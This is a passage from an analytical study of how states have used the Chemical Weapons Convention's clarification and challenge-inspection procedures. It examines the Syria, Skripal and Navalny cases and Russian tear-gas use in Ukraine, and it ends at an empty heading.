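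The case of Syria suggests that governments' reluctance to reveal intelligence is at most part of the explanation. Victims had already posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks, and the three governments that bombed Syria in 2018 knew enough to choose three buildings as targets. Bombing the buildings revealed at least as much about what the governments knew as naming them in a request would have. Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental group, asked why a government with such specific intelligence had not requested an inspection. The three governments probably wanted to punish an attack, and an inspection would have been a slow and uncertain way to do it.

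A government might also expect a retaliatory request. Cuba had already accused the United States of violating the Convention at its base at Guantánamo Bay, so American officials could guess where inspectors might want to go. Greengarden proposes that several states make the request together, and expects the Council to block any retaliation as frivolous. That expectation is too optimistic. Blocking takes 31 votes, so eleven allies of the accused state could stop the Council from blocking its request, and the accuser's allies could do the same for the original one. Managed access is a better defence, because it lets a state with nothing illegal to hide protect its other secrets.

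The last fear is that a first inspection would go badly and discredit a procedure that has never been used. Eight countries had held trial inspections by 2002, but with teams of about ten, and a large site could need many more. In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard. The OPCW has kept training its inspectors since then, but many governments have not made their own preparations. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 States Parties had not named a point of entry, and 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies that a team could use. A first inspection could easily begin with a dispute at the point of entry. The fear also reinforces itself, because every year without an inspection makes the first one a bigger event.

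These fears matter more because governments have alternatives to a challenge inspection. In the past decade the OPCW has sent experts to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom after the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals, all without a challenge inspection. Some of these were technical assistance visits, which a country can request without accusing anyone, while Syria had dedicated fact-finding bodies. Such missions probably explain much of why governments have not requested challenge inspections in recent years. They cannot explain why nobody sent inspectors to Iran, because a country that has been attacked cannot invite inspectors into a factory in another country. Governments hesitate even to take the far milder step of sending a formal clarification request.

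### Can an unused right deter?

One reply is that the right to request a challenge inspection deters cheating even if no state uses it. A government that wants a secret weapons plant knows that evidence from a defector or a satellite could lead to an inspection within days. It must keep the plant small enough to clean out quickly, prepare its staff for questions, and plan for the embarrassment of refusing entry. These precautions make cheating harder.

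The absence of inspections cannot show whether this is true, because there would be none whether the threat had stopped every would-be violator or violators had noticed that nobody carries it out. The Monterey experts leaned towards the second explanation after only five years without an inspection.

Syria is the clearest evidence against a strong claim that the threat of a challenge inspection deters violations. After it joined the Convention in 2013, any State Party could have demanded an inspection there. The OPCW (2026) reported that in January 2026 inspectors visited a military base holding undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. In May they announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The former government had kept these weapons despite the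 risk of an inspection.

Syria was an unusual case, though, because its government was fighting a civil war and Russia protected it in the Security Council. Successful deterrence is also harder to detect than failure, because a government that dropped its plans for fear of inspectors would leave no bombs to find. Better evidence would have to come from inside a government that had considered cheating. Syria's present authorities are helping the OPCW's search, so investigators may yet learn from the old government's files and officials whether it ever prepared for a challenge inspection. If it didn't, the case for silent deterrence would be much weaker.

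## Did Britain have to use Article IX after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018?

Britain did not have to use Article IX, because the treaty only encourages states to consult first. After a former spy was poisoned in Salisbury, British ministers gave Russia about a day to explain itself, then counted the lack of an explanation against it. Russia objected that Article IX allowed ten days. A month later, Russia sent Britain its own questions under the article and asked for answers within four days. Britain took the full ten days to reply.

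### A question with a day to answer

On 4 March 2018, police found Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia critically ill on a bench in Salisbury. Skripal had been an officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. A Russian court had convicted him of spying for Britain, and he had moved to England after a prisoner exchange in 2010. The poison also put a police officer, Nick Bailey, in hospital. On 30 June the same chemical poisoned Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley in nearby Amesbury, and Sturgess died on 8 July, according to McLeish's *The Skripal case*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

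Police announced on 7 March that the poison was a nerve agent, and Britain notified the OPCW the next day. By 12 March British scientists had identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed. That day the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, summoned the Russian ambassador and asked whether the Russian state had carried out the attack or had lost control of the agent. He wanted an answer by the end of the next day. He also demanded that Russia fully disclose its Novichok programme to the OPCW, according to a summary by Chatham House, a London think tank. The prime minister, Theresa May, told Parliament that without a credible response Britain would conclude that Russia had used unlawful force.

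Accepting either of Johnson's two explanations would have meant admitting that Russia had a nerve agent. Russia said that neither was true. In a note verbale on 13 March, its embassy denied any involvement and demanded samples of the chemical and a joint investigation. The embassy added that if Britain refused, Russia would assume that the British authorities had staged a provocation. *Salisbury Incident* (Yakovenko, 2018), the ambassador's long and partisan but carefully dated chronology, reproduces the note.

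On the same day, Russia's representative at the OPCW, A.V. Shulgin, told the Executive Council that Britain should use paragraph 2 of Article IX immediately if it had serious suspicions. He pointed out that the paragraph allows up to ten days for a reply and called the demand for an answer that day "absolutely unacceptable" (Shulgin, 2018, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*). The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, promised that Russia would answer a proper request on time.

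Britain did not send Russia a request for clarification under Article IX. On 14 March, Prime Minister Theresa May told Parliament that Russia had given no credible explanation and was responsible for the attack, and she expelled 23 Russian diplomats.

### What Russia demanded

Shulgin warned that Russia would require material evidence as well as a formal letter, and would conclude that Britain had no such evidence if it refused to hand any over. Lavrov claimed that the treaty gives an accused state the right to examine the substance in question. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, Vassily Nebenzia, told the Security Council on 14 March that sharing samples was mandatory.

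The text of Article IX does not support this, since it requires only the state that receives a request to provide information. Britain's representative at the OPCW made a similar point in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson* (Wilson, 2018), saying that nothing in the Convention obliged Britain to give Russia samples from a criminal investigation. Russia had a fair practical complaint, because a government may struggle to answer claims about a chemical it has not seen. But Russia did not need a sample from Salisbury to describe its own past research on nerve agents.

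Russia also complained that Johnson had asked his question only orally. This objection is weak too, because Article IX does not prescribe a form for requests.

Russia's demand for a joint investigation grew over the following weeks, and by 5 April it wanted all the material from the British inquiry, including surveillance recordings, transcripts of telephone calls and the laboratory's detailed reports. According to an aide-memoire attached to Nebenzia's *Letter dated 5 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative* (2018), Russia would take no findings seriously unless its own experts had taken part. Under paragraph 2, two states may agree to investigate together, but neither can force the other. Britain also had an obvious reason to refuse, because agreeing would have meant showing police evidence to its main suspect.

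Finally, Russia demanded consular access to both Skripals under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations and a 1965 bilateral treaty, so Article IX does not apply to this demand. The Foreign Office restricted access to Yulia because of her medical condition, and refused access to her father because he was a British citizen. On 11 April the police published a statement in Yulia's name declining the embassy's help for the time being, but the embassy doubted that she had written it.

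Russia took its proposal for a joint investigation to the Executive Council on 4 April, in a draft decision co-sponsored with China and Iran. In a statement that the OPCW circulated, Britain objected to holding the meeting before the OPCW had finished its own work on the case. Panama urged the two governments to talk, while Canada called the draft a time-wasting attempt at legal obfuscation. By Yakovenko's count, 6 members voted for the draft, 15 voted against and 17 abstained.

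The draft needed 28 votes, so it would have failed even if everyone who abstained had supported it. Russia clearly lost the vote, but the result was a less clear victory for Britain. Yakovenko points out that nearly all of the 15 opponents were military allies of Britain and the United States. Outside that group, most members who took part abstained.

### What the OPCW confirmed

Britain had meanwhile asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit under Article VIII. An advance team arrived on 19 March. Between 21 and 23 March inspectors collected environmental samples around Salisbury and blood samples from the three people then in hospital. Two laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others the blood, and all four found the nerve agent.

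On 12 April the Secretariat published the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018). The results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, a conclusion that even Yakovenko quotes. Only the confidential report named the chemical. The public summary noted that the chemical was very pure, and Britain inferred from this that a highly sophisticated laboratory had made it.

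The OPCW did not establish who had made the agent or who had used it. Britain acknowledged on 18 April, in a second *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson* (2018), that neither the OPCW nor the British laboratory at Porton Down had identified the agent's country or laboratory of origin. The head of Porton Down had said much the same on 3 April, and the next day the Foreign Office deleted a tweet in which it had said the substance came from Russia.

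Britain's case against Russia therefore rested on other evidence. It had intelligence that Russia had made small stocks of Novichoks within the previous decade and had studied how to put nerve agents on door handles. The highest concentration of the nerve agent in Salisbury was on the handle of Skripal's front door. Britain also cited earlier killings that it attributed to the Russian state, and signs that Russian intelligence had been interested in the Skripals since at least 2013. These claims may well justify the British conclusion, but the OPCW's laboratories tested none of them.

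Russia changed its position on whether Britain could ask for this help. On 13 March Shulgin told the Council it would be "legitimate" for Britain to ask the Secretariat for an independent laboratory analysis. By 5 April Russia was arguing that the Convention contains no procedure for "independent verification" of a national investigation, and on 18 April Shulgin called such verification a British invention. But Britain had asked the experts to check the identity of a chemical, which Article VIII covers.

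### Russia sends its own questions

Late on 13 April, Russia sent Britain a list of questions under paragraph 2 of Article IX, through the Technical Secretariat. Russia said the matter was urgent and asked for answers by 17 April. Wilson told the Council on 18 April that Britain would reply as soon as possible, within the ten days the Convention allows, and would share the reply with all States Parties. He regretted that Russia had not found the matter urgent when Britain asked for an explanation on 12 March.

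At the same meeting, Shulgin complained that Britain had not yet answered and seemed to be ignoring the Convention, though only five of the ten days had passed. His speech appears in *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative* (Nebenzia, 2018). Each government had now taken the other's earlier position. Russia's deadline was longer than Britain's had been, but still less than half the time the treaty allows.

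The British reply arrived on the evening of 23 April, the last permitted day, according to TASS's *Russian mission to OPCW receives UK’s answers to questions on Skripal case* (2018). The Russian mission told TASS the next day that the answers had come on time but did not deal with its most important questions. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said Britain had used the reply to repeat groundless accusations.

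Interfax's *London ignored most questions about Skripal case* (2018) reports that the Russian foreign ministry said on 4 May that it had sent Britain about 60 questions in some 40 notes, and that Britain had ignored two-thirds of them and evaded the rest. These figures covered all the ministry's correspondence about the Skripals, so they do not show how fully Britain answered the list of 13 April.

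Some of Russia's questions about the case suited Article IX better than others. In its aide-memoire of 5 April, Russia asked whether Britain had researched, developed or produced Novichoks. That is a reasonable clarification question, although the treaty allows small quantities of toxic chemicals for protective research. A demand for surveillance footage or a patient's medical records has much less to do with whether Britain was complying with the treaty. But Russia could include such demands in the same note and count each one that Britain left unanswered. Russia again answered questions with more questions after the poisoning of Alexei Navalny in 2020.

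### Which reading fits the text?

Russia argued that Britain had a duty to use Article IX. On 13 April it told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe that Britain was "bound to act" under paragraph 2, in a statement that the OSCE (2018) circulated. Five days later Nebenzia told the Security Council that he knew of no meaning of "shall" or "should" that would make consultation optional, and invited native speakers of English to correct him. In the United Nations translation of Shulgin's speech that day, states "should" hold consultations, but the English version from the OPCW has "shall".

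The treaty uses "should" for consulting first and "shall" for answering a request. Russia's reading would make that difference pointless, so Britain did not break the treaty by going elsewhere.

A legal analysis in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. It would be absurd, the analysis argues, if a state under chemical attack had to send the attacker a letter and wait ten days before defending itself. Salisbury was less extreme, since Britain was not fighting off an attack when Johnson summoned the ambassador. But it was still urgent, as the poisonings in Amesbury nearly four months later showed. If Russia had lost control of a nerve agent, British doctors and police needed to know at once how much was missing.

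The analysis adds that Britain's question fell outside paragraph 2 because Britain had already decided that Russia was probably responsible, and so was asking how Russia was involved rather than trying to settle a doubt about compliance. This argument is much less convincing, because a secret stock of nerve agent is a compliance problem whether its owner used it or lost it. British diplomats also described the question differently. Wilson told the OPCW that Britain had asked for clarification about a serious violation of the Convention. His colleague Jonathan Allen told the Security Council that the request came under Article IX, according to the United Nations' meeting summary, *Moscow ‘Highly Likely’ Behind Salisbury Chemical Attack*.

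The dispute over the ten days is harder to settle. A state must reply "as soon as possible, but in any case" within ten days, so the period is an outer limit. A government that has the answer on the first day may not wait until the tenth to give it. Russia was therefore wrong if it meant that it could always take the full period. But the state that asks cannot shorten the limit by calling its question urgent. It can also rarely prove that the other side could have answered sooner, so in practice it usually cannot show that a reply is late until the ten days have passed.

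If Johnson's question was an Article IX request, as Allen said, Russia had until 22 March to answer, and Britain could not fairly accuse it on 14 March of breaching the article. If it was not, Britain could set any deadline it liked, but Russia had no duty under paragraph 2 to answer. Britain wanted to set its own deadline and still invoke the treaty's authority. Zanders suggests in The Trench that the summons was probably meant as consultation under Article IX, which he treats as a looser step than a clarification request. That may be the reading most favourable to Britain, but informal consultation does not come with a one-day deadline either.

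Trapp writes more bluntly that Britain demanded clarification in ways inconsistent with Article IX. He says this in passing and gives no reasons, though the deadline is the most likely one. He is right if Britain meant to make a request under the article. But the demand was not necessarily illegal, because nothing in the Convention forbids a government from asking an urgent question outside Article IX.

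Russia's position was no more consistent. Nebenzia told the Security Council on 14 March that Russia considered the ultimatum null and void. A month later, Shulgin insisted that Russia had answered it immediately by denying any involvement, though a bare denial would not have satisfied paragraph 2 of Article IX.

### What Britain gained and gave up

Britain gained speed and surprise by acting outside Article IX. Mark Sedwill, the national security adviser, told a parliamentary committee on 1 May that the government had acted on an intelligence assessment without waiting for the police to finish their investigation. He said the aim was to impose heavier consequences for such attacks and to catch the Russian state off guard. The leaders of France, Germany and the United States endorsed the British assessment on 15 March. In the following weeks, 27 countries and NATO expelled more than 150 Russian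 diplomats, by McLeish's count.

Britain could probably have achieved all this and also sent a formal request. Paragraph 2 does not oblige a state to suspend other measures while it waits for an answer, so a note verbale on 12 March would not have prevented the expulsions of 14 March. The answer would have been due on 22 March, the day European Union leaders accepted the British assessment and a few days before the mass expulsions. Those governments would have had a Russian reply to examine, or could have pointed to Russia's failure to send one.

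Russia would most likely have answered a formal request with another denial. When Britain quietly asked about Novichoks in 2000, Russia replied that it had nothing to declare. But Lavrov had publicly promised to answer a formal request, and Britain never made one. A written answer would have committed Russia to a specific account of its past research, which other governments could have compared with their own intelligence. If the answer had been inadequate, Britain could have gone to the Executive Council, which would have had to inform every State Party of the request. Russia would have found it awkward to object, since it had suggested in another statement circulated by the OPCW that the Council and the Secretariat could assist with consultations.

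Zanders thought in March 2018 that so many public accusations had left direct consultation with little use, and that if Britain invoked one of the treaty's procedures, it would most likely choose formal clarification. A challenge inspection would have required extremely precise information about where someone had made or stored the agent.

As Trapp observes, Britain alluded to an undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme in its official statements but never formally pursued the matter in the OPCW. Not pursuing it was probably the more serious loss, because the police could investigate the attack in Salisbury without the treaty's help but could not make Russia account for a weapons programme on its own territory.

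Britain also gave Russia a procedural grievance that some uncommitted governments may have found reasonable. In the Security Council on 14 March, Ethiopia said it hoped for an investigation that would include consultations on the basis of the Convention, and China asked the parties to use the proper channels. No one can know whether a formal request would have won over any of the 17 governments that abstained in The Hague three weeks later, but it would have deprived Russia of its simplest argument.

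On 1 May 2018, Sedwill told the committee that investigators had not yet identified the attackers. The evidence against Russia became much stronger in September, when British prosecutors charged two Russians who had travelled under the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov with conspiracy to murder Skripal. May told Parliament that both were GRU officers. Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, then identified them as Alexander Mishkin, a GRU doctor, and Anatoliy Chepiga, a GRU officer. This evidence made Johnson's first explanation, an attack by the Russian state, far more plausible than a lost stock of nerve agent. Britain could therefore have asked Russia a much more precise question in September than it did in March, by naming the two men and asking what they had been doing in Salisbury.

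## What did formal questions about the 2020 poisoning of Alexei Navalny achieve?

The formal questions about Navalny's poisoning drew prompt replies and put hundreds of pages on the public record, but governments remained as divided as before over who had poisoned him. Russia made the first demand, to Germany, in September 2020. A year later, 45 states sent Russia four questions under paragraph 2 of Article IX. Russia replied within two days and sent its own questions to four of those states. By the end of 2021, each side was complaining that the other had not really answered.

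### The poisoning, and a visit that never happened

Navalny, an opposition politician, collapsed on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow on 20 August 2020. The pilot landed in Omsk, where doctors put him on a ventilator, and two days later an air ambulance took him to the Charité hospital in Berlin. On 2 September the German government announced that tests had found a Novichok nerve agent. McLeish's *Use of novichok agents* reports that laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the result.

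Germany asked the OPCW for technical assistance on 4 September. Two days later, hospital staff took blood and urine from Navalny while OPCW experts watched, and two designated laboratories analysed the samples. They found signs of a cholinesterase inhibitor, a chemical that disables an enzyme the nerves depend on. The OPCW (2020) announced that October that the chemical resembled the Novichoks states had added to Schedule 1 in 2019 but was not itself on the list. Russia has stressed that the public summary never uses the word Novichok, although the Director-General, Fernando Arias, has used it.

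Doctors in Omsk blamed a metabolic disorder, and on 27 August Russia said it had found no evidence of a deliberate crime. *Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (Maire, 2022), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, describes evidence against the Omsk diagnosis. Navalny's lawyers photographed hospital records that included a blood test by a Moscow laboratory. It showed a cholinesterase level of 0.47, when the normal range starts at 4.62. According to Navalny's website, the result was missing from the copy the hospital later sent the lawyers. If the photographs are genuine, Russia had its own strong evidence of poisoning.

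On 1 October 2020 Russia asked the OPCW to consider sending experts to work with Russian ones. Arias replied the next day that a team could leave at short notice, but the two sides never agreed on terms, and on 16 December Russia wrote that it did not want the visit to go ahead. It later maintained that it had never withdrawn the request and that the request had merely stopped being relevant. The Russian Federation (2021) told the Executive Council in March 2021 that it had wanted a joint analysis of the samples taken in Omsk, and that the Secretariat had insisted on conditions meant for investigations of chemical attacks. Arias said that Russia had set stricter conditions than other countries, according to the Daily Times' *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons*.

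Russia was right that a state asking for help under Article VIII decides what to ask for, as Ukraine did with its grenades. But other governments had little reason to trust a joint analysis of samples that Russia had held since August.

### Russia's demand on Germany

Russia used Article IX over Navalny a year before any other state used it against Russia. On 23 September 2020, it sent Germany a note under paragraph 2 demanding everything the German government had on the case, including test results and biological samples. It announced the demand the next day, as Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days* reports. Germany replied on 2 October, a day before the ten-day deadline.

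Russia found the reply unsatisfactory. In its *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021), it also complained that France and Sweden had never answered similar requests. If Russia invoked Article IX in those requests, the two countries broke the treaty by not answering, since a state must answer even a request it thinks is a pretext.

Still, Russia's demand on Germany was an odd use of the paragraph. As in the Salisbury case, Russia asked for evidence without saying what it thought Germany might have done wrong. It wanted the evidence for a police inquiry and had already asked for it through prosecutors.

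### Four questions from 45 states

On 5 October 2021 Britain sent Russia a note on behalf of 45 states, through the Technical Secretariat. (An Arms Control Association article about the request misprints the article it invoked as XI.) The group asked Russia for four things, summarised by Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study for the London research group VERTIC:

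- a detailed account of what Russia had done about the incident in light of its obligations under the Convention
- the results and conclusions, including an explanation of what the OPCW had found
- any further steps that Russia planned
- the state of its talks with the OPCW about a visit

Russia had until 15 October to reply. The group also asked the Secretariat to send the questions to every State Party, so the bilateral request was public from the first day.

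The 45 states' questions concerned Article VII, which obliges each state to enforce the Convention's bans at home. They did not ask whether the Russian state had poisoned Navalny. Speaking for the group in *Addressing the threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2021), Bulgaria reminded the Council that the OPCW's experts had no mandate to find out who poisoned Navalny, how, or where the poison came from.

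The 45 states had good reasons to ask this way. A state has to deal with a chemical attack on its territory whoever carried it out, so Russia could not answer the questions just by denying that its agents were involved. The states also did not have to prove who was responsible, which probably made it easier to gather signatures. Meier and Kelle (2021), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, add that the wording would have let Russia save face by treating the poisoning as an ordinary crime, opening an investigation and letting the OPCW in.

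Russia had less reason to take this way out than they suggest. On the day of the request, the US government said that officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had poisoned Navalny (statement reproduced by HSToday, 2021). If Russia had opened an investigation, the US would have expected it to end with the arrest of Russian officers. The European Union had already imposed sanctions on six Russians and one organisation a year earlier, so a candid answer could hardly have spared Russia that penalty.

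Chalmers and Wingo raise a different objection, that the questions did not invite Russia to address what the askers believed. Several of the 45 were convinced that the Russian state had used a Russian nerve agent, a far graver matter than a poor police inquiry. The wording also made evasion easy, because a government asked to describe its actions can do so at great length, and a report that its police interviewed hundreds of people and found nothing would be an answer of sorts.

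A blunt question might not have worked better. Germany and six other states asked Russia in 2023 whether it had used riot control agents in combat in Ukraine, and Russia said it had not.

Narrow questions of fact would have been more promising, because other governments could have checked the answers. Police in Omsk had taken Navalny's clothes and never returned them. By October 2021, Bellingcat had named seven FSB officers who it said had followed him, and had published a telephone call in which, by its account, a member of the FSB unit said he had been sent to Omsk to treat the clothing. The FSB dismissed the call as a provocation, but Russian authorities admitted that they had kept Navalny under surveillance. The 45 states could have asked where the clothes were, what tests on them had shown, and which officers had been in Tomsk on 20 August. Russia might still have refused to answer,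 but everyone would have known which facts it was refusing to give.

### What Russia sent back

Russia replied on 7 October, eight days early. Its ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, told a Russian talk show that he had walked across the conference hall and handed Arias the file, according to TASS's *Attempts in OPCW to throw spotlight on Navalny again politicized* (2021). The enclosures ran to 231 pages. According to Meier and Kelle, they included correspondence with the OPCW, previously confidential exchanges with Germany, France and Sweden, news articles, and questions that a far-right party had asked in the German parliament.

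An annex covered the police inquiry. According to *The Navalny Case* (Shulgin, 2021), police had interviewed about 230 people and collected more than 100 items, and specialists had run 64 biochemical tests and found no trace of organophosphorus compounds, the class that includes nerve agents. Investigators therefore saw no grounds for a criminal case.

The United Kingdom (2021) told the annual Conference in November that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four questions". That seems too strong if Shulgin described the annex accurately, because the annex then reported actions (interviews and tests) and their result. The better criticism is that Russia did not explain the OPCW's finding. Paragraph 2 requires a state to show how its information resolves the matter, and Russia's negative tests made the matter more puzzling, since laboratories elsewhere had found a nerve agent in Navalny.

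Russia said that Germany and its partners were withholding the evidence Russian police needed to open a criminal case. This was a weak excuse, because Russian doctors had treated Navalny for two days before anybody in Germany saw him, and the police had his clothes. If the German results contradicted the Russian ones, that was a reason to investigate further.

### Which of Russia's questions belonged under Article IX?

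In the note of 7 October, Russia also made a counter-request, meaning a clarification request sent back to states that have just made one. It put questions to Germany, France, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the Secretariat. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Ninth Session* (2021) lists five groups of questions and those who were to answer them.

| What Russia wanted to know | Who was to answer | Connection with compliance |
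|---|---|---|
| Who travelled with Navalny from Omsk to Berlin, and for whom that person worked | Germany | None |
| Why nobody told Russia about the OPCW's visit to Berlin | Germany, Secretariat | Slight, since the treaty requires no notice |
| Why others were concealing the role of Maria Pevchikh, a colleague of Navalny's | Germany, United Kingdom | None |
| Why a water bottle had traces of chemicals on it, and why Russian police could not have the bottle or question Pevchikh | Germany, United Kingdom | Indirect, through the duty to give legal assistance |
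| Why the formula of the poison was still secret | Germany, France, Sweden, Secretariat | The closest to a real doubt |

Chalmers and Wingo conclude that these questions do not obviously relate to any specific doubt about compliance. They are right about the questions as Russia wrote them. Most are questions a criminal investigator would ask, and Russia itself conceded that Germany had not needed to notify Russia or get its consent before asking the OPCW for help.

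But Russia could have turned its question about the formula into a proper clarification request. In March it had argued that Germany knew of an unlisted chemical that could be used as a weapon and was obliged to disclose it to the OPCW. Shulgin also alleged that Western countries had studied such chemicals for years in breach of the Convention. Russia could have asked each laboratory whether it had made the substance, how much, and for what purpose. Those questions would have been fair, and a state doing permitted protective research could have answered them easily. Instead, Russia asked why everybody was hiding the formula, which assumed the wrongdoing it should have asked about.

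The 45 states' own questions did not all fit Article IX either. Those about the Russian investigation followed from Article VII. Another was about Russia's talks with the OPCW on a technical assistance visit, which no state has a duty to host. That question is defensible only as one about a related matter that was "ambiguous", which Article IX also allows.

### Four replies and a month of complaints

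Russia demanded answers by 16 October, a day before the treaty's ten-day limit ended. The tenth day after its note was a Sunday, and all four governments replied on Monday 18 October. Russia accepted that they had met the time limit, so the 2018 quarrel over deadlines was not repeated.

Germany answered some of the questions directly, writing that no German officials had been on the flight. *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021) reports that Germany also corrected the premise of the question about the bottle. Russia believed that Pevchikh had bought the bottle at an airport, but Germany's experts had tested one from Navalny's hotel room and found the same substance as in his body. Britain pointed out that the press had already described Pevchikh's work for Navalny's anti-corruption organisation.

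Russia's complaint about the formula had some merit. Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021) reports that Sweden said it had acted at Germany's request and referred Russia to Germany. Germany referred Russia to the OPCW and its published report, from which the Secretariat had removed the formula at Germany's insistence. The Secretariat had earlier told Russia to ask Germany. By Russia's account, Germany had once given a franker reason for withholding the formula, that it would reveal what the German armed forces knew about chemical weapons. That may well have been a sound reason, and it would have been a better reply than another referral.

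France said its own analysis had led to the same conclusion as Germany's. It declined to provide the legal assistance Russian prosecutors had requested and said it was up to Russia to open a credible inquiry.

On 2 November, Russia called the four replies "bereft of substance" in a second *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Eighth Session* (2021). Britain sent another note three days later. On 15 November, Russia repeated its questions and quoted paragraph 2 on what a reply must contain. Two weeks later, Britain accused Russia of failing to meet the same requirement. No neutral body was responsible for settling the dispute.

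A smaller dispute, over a date, shows how little good documents could achieve by this stage. In a draft of its annual report, the Secretariat had written that it sent a team at Germany's request on 20 August 2020, the day Navalny fell ill. The Russian Federation (2021) told the Council in July 2021 that this essentially confirmed a provocation planned abroad. Germany said the date was a technical error and had its original request declassified. The OPCW (2021) published the letter, dated 4 September 2020, on 3 August 2021. The letter should have settled so simple a question, but in November Russia was still writing that the Secretariat could not say which date was correct.

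### Two readings of the result

Meier and Kelle think Russia rejected the least confrontational solution available. They point out that Russia had demanded the use of paragraph 2 after Salisbury, and that it now used the procedure to protect itself. Russia saw the request as a planned political campaign by governments that had already decided who was guilty. As proof, Shulgin said the American, British and Belgian ambassadors had tried to stop him from taking the floor to respond.

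Shulgin was right that several of the 45 states had already made up their minds, but the treaty does not require a state to be undecided before it asks a question, and he did get to speak. Russia's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a wish to clarify what happened. If Russia had believed that Germany invented the poisoning, it would have had good reason to invite the OPCW to test the Omsk samples on the OPCW's terms, because a negative result would have discredited the German case. Meier and Kelle's reading fits the facts better, although they give too little weight to the American accusation that accompanied the offer.

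The exchange did get Russia to commit in writing to an account of its inquiry, which anyone can now compare with the photographed blood test. It also made public diplomatic letters that would otherwise have stayed secret for years. The number of states behind the joint statements on the case rose from 45 in October to 55 at the end of November, though Russia's reply may have had nothing to do with that. Navalny's supporters learned nothing new about who had poisoned him.

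### What the 45 states did not do

The 45 states could have taken their questions to the Executive Council under paragraph 4. The main advantage of that route is publicity, which they had already arranged, and getting much more from the Council would have required votes. For example, setting up a group of experts to compare Russia's 64 negative tests with the OPCW's results would probably have needed the support of 28 members. Only 15 of the 45 states held seats at the October session, according to the list of participants in the OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Eighth Session of the Executive Council* (2021), so they would have had to win over 13 more governments. The Council heard statements on the case from eight countries and took no decision on it.

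They also had too few states to call a special session of the Conference, which requires 65. This mattered less because the Conference's annual meeting was due eight weeks after the request, and they used it to make another joint statement.

A challenge inspection was the only strong measure that the group could have forced through alone. The group held 15 seats, so its opponents could have mustered at most 26 of the 31 votes needed to block an inspection. Inspectors could have gone to two Russian institutes that Bellingcat had named, believing that they were leading the work on Novichoks. Meier and Kelle doubted that inspectors would find anything, and feared that Russia would retaliate or threaten to leave the treaty. Russia could also have kept the inspectors from testing for the poison, because it was not on the treaty's schedules.

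Britain instead took the matter to the United Nations, sending the notes to the Secretary-General, the General Assembly and the Security Council on 18 November 2021 (United Kingdom, *Letter dated 18 November 2021 from the Permanent Representative*, 2021). The General Assembly condemned the use of a toxic chemical against Navalny in Russia, but that paragraph of its resolution does not identify who used it (UN General Assembly, *Implementation of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling*).

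The October 2021 questions were still unresolved when Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Governments did ask about his death through the Council, and in 2026 Britain was pressing Russia to answer under paragraph 4, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

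## What has happened when requests went through the Executive Council?

The Executive Council has obtained answers for the governments that asked, but it is not known to have judged whether any answer was good enough. In 2025 it handled questions under paragraph 4 of Article IX about chemical attacks in Sudan, and in 2026 it handled questions under the same paragraph about Navalny's death. An earlier question about tear gas in Ukraine also reached the Council, though probably by a different legal route.

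### Tear gas at the Ukrainian front

In October 2023 Germany and six other states asked Russia whether it had used riot control agents in combat in Ukraine. Russia could not have said yes without admitting a violation. It said no and sent a counter-request. Both requests then went to the Council as official papers of its 104th session (EC-104/NAT.6 and EC-104/NAT.7).

Sources differ on which part of Article IX the seven states used. In *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) told the Council that Russia still owed a plausible explanation under paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 2, the bilateral route, fits their request, but paragraph 3 fits poorly because it concerns only information that the Council already has.

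The numbers on the two papers are not evidence that paragraph 4 was used either. The OPCW gives a "NAT" number to any national paper that a state wants the Council to see, and OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) lists several Russian diplomatic notes under the same label. When five states did use paragraph 4 in 2026, the Council's chair also forwarded their request to Russia in a separate document. The 2023 exchange was therefore most likely a bilateral one under paragraph 2 that the two sides then shared with the Council. If so, the Council had no duty to obtain an answer, and the 60-day period after which a state can request a special session of the Conference never began.

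Governments later learned about tear gas at the front from grenades and soil samples from Ukraine, in which laboratories found CS, rather than from Russia's answer. By March 2026 Ukraine had documented more than 12,500 cases, according to the Netherlands' statement to the Council (2026). In July 2025 the Dutch and German governments had also published evidence that Russia was using chloropicrin, a choking agent, which is a more serious allegation than the use of tear gas.

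The European Union argues that the number of cases and the laboratory results together point to systematic Russian use. That is a reasonable inference, but the count comes from Ukraine, and the laboratories could not show who had fired the grenades. Russia took advantage of these gaps in October 2024, when it gave the OPCW a paper accusing Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and riot control agents against soldiers, officials and civilians, and then sent the paper to the United Nations (Russian Federation, 2024).

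Russia also asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit in July 2025. The two sides were still discussing legal and technical questions that November. A year later, Russia was hoping to receive the experts in 2027, according to *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia. Even a visit in January 2027 would come 18 months after the request.

### Who may name the attacker?

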